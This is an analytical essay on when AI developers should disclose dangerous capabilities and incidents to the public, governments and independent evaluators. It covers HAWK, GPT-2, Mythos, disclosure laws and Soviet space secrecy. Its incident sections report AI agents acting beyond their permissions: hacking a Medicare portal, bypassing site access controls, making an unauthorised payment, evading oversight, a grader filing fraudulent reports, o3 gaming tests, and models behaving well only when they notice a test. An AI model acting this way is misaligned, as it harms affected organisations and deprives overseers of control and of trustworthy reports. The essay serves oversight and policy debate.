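In a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom argues that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others. It might publish its safety methods and goals, which he thinks would probably be good for everyone, and keep its source code private. He would make exceptions to openness for particular dangerous applications, such as the code for autonomous weapons, but he notes that most basic AI research has no particular application. The same technique may have both helpful and harmful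 uses, and a developer that publishes it can't limit it to the helpful ones.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication is more useful to attackers or to defenders. Its usefulness to attackers depends largely on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. It also depends on whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it.

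Different parts of a publication help different people. An insight is most valuable to a strong research team that had narrowly missed it, while working code helps people with less skill. Trained weights, the numbers that make a model work, help those who couldn't afford to train one.

Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new and enough of them then work on a remedy, but a remedy has to be possible and has to reach the people who need it. Software does well on both counts because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant visiting every door. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would help defenders even less, because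 knowing it doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that AI would often be more like the locks than the software. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only misuse, though. A publication that helped attackers slightly more than defenders might still be justified if it advanced science or let outsiders see what a laboratory was doing.

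Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have them set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a field that can agree on a norm, but it is less helpful to a company that knows a careless rival will publish next month, because the company's silence would then mostly deprive defenders of a month's warning.

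### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security has a routine for dangerous findings called coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The finder privately gives the software's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and they agree on how long the maker needs to fix it. The maker sends users a patch, and then the finder publishes the flaw so that people who haven't updated know they should and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If the agreed time runs out without a patch, the finder usually publishes anyway.

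The routine would work badly without the deadline. A company that could keep a flaw quiet indefinitely would have little reason to spend money on fixing it, and in the meantime a criminal might find it independently. Publishing an unpatched flaw does expose innocent users, but people who set deadlines are betting that the threat of publication will prompt enough patches to make up for this. That bet is reasonable when a patch takes weeks, but much less so when a fix would take ten years or doesn't exist.

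### HAWK, June and July 2026

Anthropic followed most of this routine in 2026, after its own model found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures prove mathematically who sent a message. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of a selection process at NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model took about 60 hours and used about $100,000 worth of computing, supervised by one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

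Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also asked academics to confirm the finding and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, though it didn't name the agencies or companies. It published the attack on 28 July and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter, says the withdrawal came about 17 hours after the announcement, and rightly adds that the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

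HAWK's designers could have fixed the scheme by doubling the size of its parameters, but they said this would make it uncompetitive (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, admits in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that they had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of it.

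The weeks of silence don't seem to have prevented any harm. Nobody was using HAWK, so an attacker who heard about the weakness in June would have had nothing to attack. The full-size versions remained far too strong to break in practice, and Anthropic's published code works only on a smaller version that the designers had offered as a target for researchers. The delay gave the designers time to check the result and decide what to do, which is a good reason for a delay but not a security reason.

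The silence also had a small downside. On 25 June four other researchers published what they thought might be a much more powerful attack on HAWK. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending about two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts trying to make it work with AI models, and finding that one of its assumptions was wrong. By the time he published this, on 5 July, HAWK's designers knew about a different attack that worked. He might have spent those days on the flawed attack even if he had known about the working one, but the silence kept him from making that choice.

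Anthropic probably couldn't have kept the secret for much longer. Qtonic Quantum reports that another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to produce a different, weaker attack in a draft dated 17 July. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, observes that Anthropic's attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and Daan van Gent, who had worked on earlier attacks, thought that only one modest step had been missing. Leiden University also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, but this is weaker evidence because everyone knew by then that an attack existed, which helps considerably in finding one.

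A flaw in encryption that people already use would be much harder to handle, and Anthropic asks in its post what researchers should do if a model finds one. A short deadline would be dangerous, since banks, browser makers and phone manufacturers can't all replace a cipher in a month. But a long one would give other people with similar models time to find the same flaw. Thousands of organisations would also need to know before the public did, and it is doubtful that so many could keep the secret. Anthropic has no answer yet and wants academia, government and industry to help find one. Qtonic Quantum advises organisations to list the encryption they use, so that they can act quickly when a flaw is announced. This is sensible advice, although the company sells such inventories.

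### GPT-2, 2019

Someone who finds a flaw in HAWK or in ordinary software can tell whoever is responsible for it. In February 2019, OpenAI tried to apply the same idea to a danger that nobody in particular was responsible for. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible English, and feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It announced the model but held back the weights of the larger versions, planning to release them in stages. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the phrase from computer security.

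Shevlane and Dafoe describe how critics of OpenAI's decision to delay releasing GPT-2 also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and should be open for that reason, because researchers needed them to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common before software flaws are disclosed.

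The students had shown that people with their training could copy GPT-2. Most fraudsters don't have that training, so OpenAI's restriction may have kept the model from some of them, at least until the students published their copy.

A better objection is that it was unclear how anyone should use the extra months. A software maker can use a delay to write a patch. Readers could be told to be more skeptical, but then they might stop believing true things as well. Software that detects machine-written text seemed more promising, and a team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover partly to help develop it. When the team filtered Grover's fake articles through a detector, the ones that got past were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples. OpenAI's delay also gave people time to get used to the idea of machine-written text, which was probably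 of some use. GPT-2 is now only of historical interest, since anyone can download far stronger models for free.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic held back a model in 2026, it had a much clearer purpose for the delay. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which later found the weakness in HAWK, and said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find and repair the flaws in their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access and urges governments to treat such models as an urgent national security matter.

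Shevlane and Dafoe thought that disclosing software flaws generally helped defenders. That still seems right for any single flaw, since somebody can patch it. But patching one flaw doesn't stop a model that can find the next thousand. It therefore makes sense to disclose the flaws, telling the software's maker first, and to restrict access to the model, as Project Glasswing roughly did.

OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 announced what their models could do but withheld access to them. The Soviet Union did almost the opposite with Vostok, keeping its preparations secret until the flight was under way. If the purpose was to let people prepare, the AI developers had to announce something, since a company won't hire more engineers to deal with a threat it has never heard of. A developer that mainly wanted to slow its competitors would have had more reason to keep the model secret.

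The closest Soviet parallel is the secrecy about Vostok's rocket, a modified missile whose power was obvious to everyone after the flight. But the Soviet authorities did not want to help anyone else defend against it.

Restricted access protects those who get it more than those who don't. A large technology company could search its own code with Mythos Preview in April. A small firm, or the volunteers behind widely used software, mostly had to use weaker models unless a participant in the programme checked their code for them. This would matter little if attackers also had only weaker models, so the restriction works best while no comparable model is available elsewhere. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that other leading AI companies were making similar announcements.

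Anthropic's own restriction on general access was short. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for anyone to use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was now restricting what people could use the model for, rather than who could use it. This gave far more defenders access, but it relied on the safeguards to detect dangerous requests, which is difficult because an engineer testing a system and a criminal attacking it may make the same request.

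### What outsiders could establish about Mythos

Whether the nine-week restriction on Mythos Preview was too long, too short or unnecessary depends on how dangerous the model was. Most people had no way to test that, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which is what a bank or a power company would most want to know.

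Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after Fable 5 came out, reviews the public evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

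These figures also give a rough estimate of how much time Anthropic could gain by restricting access. If other developers had merely kept to the trend, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. That is enough time to patch many flaws, but hardly enough to replace old equipment that nobody can update.

Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already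 checked with other AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools.

Epoch concluded that the abilities were not just hype, and that if everyone had them, software makers would probably have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This supports some period of restriction, but it doesn't show that nine weeks was the right length or that Anthropic chose the right organisations.

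### Danger as a selling point

Saying that a model is too dangerous to release is also good advertising. Customers and investors hear that the company has something powerful, and most of them can't check. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Even people who took the danger seriously had doubts. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50" on the question, although his own organisation had published a video about the model's significance within days of the announcement.

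A restriction can also protect a company's market position. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders are often right to be sceptical when insiders say they must keep something secret. Saarinen worries about mathematicians' and cryptographers' growing dependence on closed American models, which reminds him of the US government's attempts to control the spread of cryptography in the 1990s. He wants powerful open models, so that neither companies nor governments can decide who does the research.

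A company may profit from a claim that is true, and Epoch's review suggests that this was partly the case with Anthropic's claim. The early release of Fable 5 counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic was trying to keep a valuable model scarce, but a company might restrict a model for nine weeks, enjoy the publicity and then sell it to everyone. The credits don't settle the matter either, because free use costs the company money but is also a common way to win customers.

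It helps if outsiders can check the danger themselves. They could with HAWK, because Anthropic published code that anyone could run, and a cryptographer on the NIST mailing list confirmed the result within about five hours. Anthropic could not do the same for Mythos Preview without giving up the restriction. But it could let the makers of the affected software publish each flaw once they had patched it, with the date and some account of how the model had found it. Outsiders could then test whether an older model with the same budget also found the flaw in the unpatched code.

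## The case for telling the public early

When Anthropic found the flaw in HAWK, and again when it restricted Mythos Preview, it decided who would hear first, and everyone else had to rely on its judgement. Supporters of early public disclosure would give developers much less of this choice. They argue that people exposed to a risk have a claim to know about it, that governments need time to prepare, and that other developers can learn from a failure only if they hear of it. Even the Soviet state announced Gagarin's flight before it ended, partly so that strangers could help rescue him.

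### Models that only their makers use

People usually learn what an AI model can do after its release, when customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, whether or not the developer approves. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, so outsiders know only what the developer tells them.

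Internal models can also be riskier than the ones customers get. Companies often let their researchers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with even harmful requests. They may also let a model read private code, run programs on the company's servers or start training another model. Kwon and Casper think the public should care about these risks even if every released model is safe, because companies use internal models to build their next models.

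In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues observe that society gets no direct benefit from internal deployment, while the dangers can spread well beyond the company. This is probably the best basis for the public's claim to know about it. People who take an experimental drug hope to get better and have signed a consent form, but patients whose hospital loses its computers to an AI agent never agreed to the risk. The public may still benefit later from what internal models discover.

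In November 2026, the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests have shown these stronger models to be difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

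An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed the training of one recent model to allow for more security.

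Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how many employees share these fears, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputes in its reply that the models exist, and Anthropic's reply strengthens the case for disclosure. If a model can be dangerous before its release, announcing it on release day is too late, and the company might never announce a model it never releases. OpenAI replied that releases may slow down, but that would do little to protect people whom an unreleased model might harm.

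Silence also leaves room for rumours. By 1973, Oberg had collected about a dozen stories of cosmonauts who had supposedly died or run into serious trouble on secret missions (*Uncovering Soviet Disasters*, 1988). In one, a cosmonaut was trapped in orbit in May 1960 after his capsule headed the wrong way. The first Korabl-Sputnik did turn the wrong way that month, but nobody was aboard. Oberg concluded that all the stories of deaths in flight were baseless, and that Western guesses had almost always been far worse than the truth. A developer that says nothing about its internal models may likewise get a worse reputation than it deserves.

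### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

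OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that compiles press reports, describes a five-paragraph message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the email. The news was public by 24 September, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay.

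That was 14 weeks after the breach, and OpenAI was not equally responsible for all of the delay. For up to eight weeks it apparently didn't know what its agent had done. For the next four it knew and didn't tell the Australians. The government was responsible for the last two weeks. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing, but Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September. A rule requiring developers to disclose what they know would have shortened only the middle four weeks.

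During those four weeks, OpenAI was more or less following a policy of waiting until the work was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's account, OpenAI wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed report, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for its response as well as for the breach. During the delay, anyone else who found the flaw could presumably have used it. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and Services Australia had reacted at the same speed, the agency would have confirmed the flaw about four weeks earlier.

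Services Australia had a strong claim to be told in August, but the public's claim is less clear. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information, so there was nothing for individual Australians to do. Announcing the flaw before Services Australia had fixed it would also have helped attackers.

A better reason for telling the public, once the flaw was fixed, is accountability. OpenAI had let an agent operate on the live internet without the usual safeguards, and its staff took weeks to notice what the agent had done. Voters can reasonably want to know that even if nobody was hurt. When Australians found out, their government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it gained another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

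OpenAI now publishes reports of incidents of this kind, and released six on 16 September under a new framework. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents by 16 October. Most of them happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 26 June, for example, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI discovered this in September.

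A company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, so early disclosure depends heavily on monitoring. OpenAI told Forlini's readers in its published report that it had extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The latest incident on the list is a small sign that this is working. A model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on 6 October, and the incident was public within ten days.

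### Time for governments to prepare

Governments can prepare for more capable AI only if they have some idea when it is coming. Stix and colleagues argue that this has been possible so far because progress has been publicly visible and fairly predictable. They worry that preparation will become much harder if companies use internal models to automate AI research and outsiders cannot see the results.

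Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical calculation. Suppose that better algorithms make AI training three times as efficient each year, so that a developer needs only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance. Now suppose that an internal model speeds up the research and the yearly factor becomes nine. Efficiency then triples in six months, since 9^½ = 3, and the developer makes a year's progress in half the time. The rate of progress has therefore doubled, not tripled as they say. If it had tripled, the yearly factor would be 3³, or 27, and a year's progress would take four months.

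The calculation also shows that a fixed delay can hide more as progress speeds up. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Over that long, a company's best algorithms become about 1.7 times as efficient at the slower rate and three times as efficient at the faster one. A government that assumed public models were only slightly behind internal ones would be increasingly wrong, even if the delay stayed the same. Actual progress is unlikely to be this smooth, and efficiency is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

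Stix and colleagues want companies to give selected government agencies a description of each highly advanced model, including its abilities and safety tests, before using it internally. They also want companies and governments to write joint emergency plans that set out who would do what. Other dangerous industries already work somewhat like this. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

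Governments would need plenty of notice. In Australia, news of a breach took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, and a new law will take until at least 2027. A few days' warning before a release might be enough to alert a security agency, but not to train staff or replace vulnerable equipment.

However, a company can warn a government without telling the public, which is roughly what Stix and colleagues recommend. They think there are good reasons to give the public "minimal or only high-level information" about internal models, partly to avoid encouraging a race. Companies might publish their safety procedures and say who oversees them, but share details of the models' capabilities only with officials.

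Confidential briefings would leave out many of the people who have to prepare. An American company would probably brief the American government, but its agent might break into a website in Australia. Hospitals, banks and power companies would have to do much of the work themselves, and the briefings might not reach them. Voters also couldn't tell whether their government had been warned and had done nothing. A short public statement that a company was using a model with strong hacking abilities would help all of these people without revealing how the model was trained or which attacks it had found.

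### What the law requires

California enacted a law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted its RAISE Act that December. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, but the RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper describe both as they stood in January 2026, and legislators may have amended them since. The two laws impose nearly identical duties on large frontier developers:

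| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks | The public | Yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days |
| A transparency report on a new frontier model | The public | Before the model goes to outside users |
| A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | State officials, in confidence | Every quarter |
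| A report of a critical safety incident | State officials | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| A report of an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The authorities | Within 24 hours |

Publishing a framework was already common practice when SB 53 required developers to put theirs on their websites "clearly and conspicuously". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, the first in 2023.

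The public therefore learns how a developer plans to handle risks and gets a report on each model the developer releases. Only officials get the regular reports on internal models, and these are summaries without the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that would let officials check the summaries independently. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. New York will at least make developers register, so that its officials know which companies to ask, while California had no such register.

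The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents to regulators even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The Act probably covers most internal deployment, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but Kwon and Casper note that the boundaries are untested.

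These rules might not have helped Services Australia much. New York's law was not yet in force. If the Medicare breach counted as a critical safety incident under California's law, which is uncertain, and the 15 days ran from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australians. But the report would have gone to Californian officials. The law allows them to inform the federal government and other state agencies, which would not by itself have alerted Services Australia. A duty to tell whoever runs the damaged or breached system would have been more useful.

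### Whether other developers would learn

Developers can also learn from each other's mistakes. If a company hides a failure, or a method for preventing one, its competitors may build equally capable models without the safeguard, and researchers elsewhere may spend months working out what the company already knows. The delay is often innocent, since it takes time to write up research properly. But a safety method can also help sell a product, and a company that describes its failures honestly may get worse press than one that keeps quiet. Requiring every developer to publish would reduce the disadvantage in the press.

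Forlini describes an incident from OpenAI's list in which a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although the question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning. A second model, which graded the work, did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that graders rewarded cheating in the same way in earlier training, and that this may have led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Other developers who read this can check whether their own graders make the same mistake.

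But it might not check. The space programmes of the 1960s offer some evidence, because the Soviet authorities hid a fatal accident six years before a similar one in the United States.

Valentin Bondarenko was 24, the youngest of the first group of cosmonauts. On 23 March 1961, as Oberg recounts from a later Soviet article, he was finishing a ten-day isolation exercise in a pressure chamber with an oxygen-rich atmosphere. He removed some medical sensors, cleaned his skin with cotton wool soaked in alcohol and threw the wool away without looking, and it landed on a hot plate. Fires burn much more fiercely in extra oxygen, and his training suit caught fire. The doctor on duty needed at least several minutes to release the pressure inside before he could open the hatch. Bondarenko died of his burns hours later.

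The trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko died in March 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. In April the Soviet defence minister issued a top-secret order that his family should receive everything "as befits the family of a cosmonaut". Two émigrés published partly garbled accounts of the death in the West in 1982 and 1984, and Soviet readers first learned of it in April 1986, when Yaroslav Golovanov described it in the newspaper *Izvestiya*. These accounts came much too late for the American astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, who died in January 1967 when fire broke out in the pure oxygen of their Apollo 1 cabin during a ground test.

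Oberg argues that knowing a cosmonaut had died this way might have been enough to prevent the American fire. Both cabins contained material that burned easily in oxygen, and neither had a quick-release hatch or effective fire-fighting equipment. He also quotes Nikita Khrushchev, who was in power when Bondarenko died. Ten years later, after three other cosmonauts were killed, Khrushchev said that the cause should be made public and the Americans told, so that scientists could prevent it from happening again.

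Charles, in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, doubts that the news would have made any difference. After a vigorous debate, NASA had chosen pure oxygen to save weight. It could already have learned of the danger from at least seven oxygen-related fires in American test facilities. Three occurred in uncrewed tests of Apollo life-support systems, at least one of them in pure oxygen at the pressure planned for the cabin. Another fire, in 1965, killed two Navy divers.

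NASA was also slow to learn from Soviet mistakes that were public. Three cosmonauts died in 1971 when their cabin lost air on the way down, and from then on Soviet crews wore pressure suits for the return. NASA did not provide similar suits on the Space Shuttle until after it lost Challenger and its crew in 1986. Charles concludes that one more warning, however graphic, probably would not have changed much.

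Some of his examples are weaker than others. The oxygen fire that killed two Air Force technicians came only four days after Apollo 1, which was hardly enough time to change a procedure. The Navy divers were in a chamber at 8.6 times normal atmospheric pressure, so spacecraft engineers could tell themselves that their case was different. The fires in Apollo's own equipment are much harder to dismiss. If those didn't persuade NASA, a report about a hot plate in a Soviet training chamber probably wouldn't have either.

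A dead cosmonaut might still have made more of an impression than burnt equipment, and a full account would have drawn attention to the hatch that the doctor couldn't open. Nobody can know whether that would have been enough. But the Soviets could have published the account without revealing anything about their rockets. The main drawback would have been embarrassment, and even a small chance of saving three lives would have justified that.

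Oberg has a better example in the first spacewalk, in March 1965, because NASA had many oxygen fires of its own to study but hardly anyone had walked in space. Alexei Leonov had so much trouble moving and holding on outside his spacecraft that he nearly died, but Soviet statements described the spacewalk as effortless. According to Oberg, NASA therefore underestimated the problem, and in 1966 an American astronaut got into serious trouble in the same way.

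The same distinction probably matters for AI. Developers who have seen their own agents cheat on tests may not learn much from hearing that a competitor's agents do it too. They would learn more from a kind of failure they haven't seen, or from an explanation of a familiar one, such as that the grader rewards cheating.

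## The case for telling independent evaluators first

Much of the evidence about whether a model is safe would also interest competitors and criminals. Publishing this evidence gives it to them, but if a company keeps it secret, everyone else has to take the company's word. Tiered disclosure, which means telling different audiences at different times, is an attempt to avoid both problems. A developer could hide its training methods from rivals for years and still show them early to a few outsiders who judge whether it is being careful. The public would learn about them later, and in less detail.

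According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company therefore lets evaluators see this information and has them publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that publication alone wouldn't be enough, because many of the details need an expert to interpret them. It proposes that independent experts with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

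Stix and colleagues wanted companies to brief governments in confidence, whereas an independent evaluator normally publishes something at the end. But telling evaluators first relies heavily on a small number of people. If they see too little, or see it too late, the public is no better off than if the company had kept quiet, and may be worse off if it believes that somebody has checked the results.

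### What an evaluator has to see

Developers have often given outside testers a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of areas including hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. These tests can show a lot about what a model can do, but only if the testers have the right version.

If a public model refuses an evaluator's request to break into a server, that is evidence that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but hardly any evidence that the model lacks the skill. The skill still matters because a criminal may find a way round the safeguard, and the company's staff may be using a version without it, as OpenAI was when its agent broke into the Medicare portal. So an evaluator needs a version without some of the safeguards to measure the skill, and the public version to measure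 how well the safeguards hold.

Evaluators also benefit from reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. If a model cheated to reach the right answer, its reasoning may contain evidence of that, but someone who saw only the answer would mark it correct.

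An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, warns that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore underestimate the agents the company's engineers are running. Solaiman adds that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, which few companies will want to hand over.

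Testing a model can show that it cheats without showing why. If a grading model rewarded cheating during training, as Yoshua Bengio suspects happened before the break-in at Hugging Face, the evidence is in the training records. One of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the methods people use to align or control them or their successors.

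A model can do more damage inside the company than in a chat window, so evaluators also have to know who uses it internally, what permissions it has and whether anyone is monitoring it.

Incident records can show evaluators failures that are too rare to appear in their own tests. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in a million runs. An evaluator who watches 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01. A company that has logged a billion runs should have about a thousand examples, if it has looked for them. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach after reviewing billions of runs, and an outside test of ordinary size would probably not have produced a similar case.

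Staff interviews let evaluators ask about things nobody wrote down, such as what happens when a monitor raises an alarm at three in the morning, or who objected to a decision and why. Evaluators can also ask follow-up questions on the spot, before anyone has had time to polish the answer. For a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR used interviews with key employees alongside existing internal documents and written answers to its questions.

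All this takes time, and evaluators haven't always had enough. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* covers METR's concerns about its hurried evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. A short test can reveal real problems, but if it finds none, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Why the findings have to come before the decision

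An evaluation just before release can inform a developer's decision about whether to sell a model, but it comes too late for decisions about whether to continue training it, whether to let staff use it and what permissions to give it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies this to the Hugging Face break-in. Outside testers usually received only the final version of a model, and the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing that version couldn't have caught it. A model might also run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or interfere with the training of its successor, long before any customer sees it. Apollo also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, as a difficulty. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass the final one, but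 it would have more trouble deceiving someone who also had the logs of its ordinary work.

Published findings have often come late. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, but their full technical report is dated 19 November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Anthropic had presumably heard the results before the launch, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model would have had to wait four weeks for the details.

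Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports have taken longer. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of one section of a February report, and expected Anthropic to change the public version afterwards. Its reviews of two sections of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November. A review that comes out after two or three months can correct the record and improve the next report, but it can't change anything the company has already done based on the original.

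Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing things such as safety culture in depth, monitor fast-changing ones automatically, and look again after a major release or a serious incident.

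### Who reviewed Vostok

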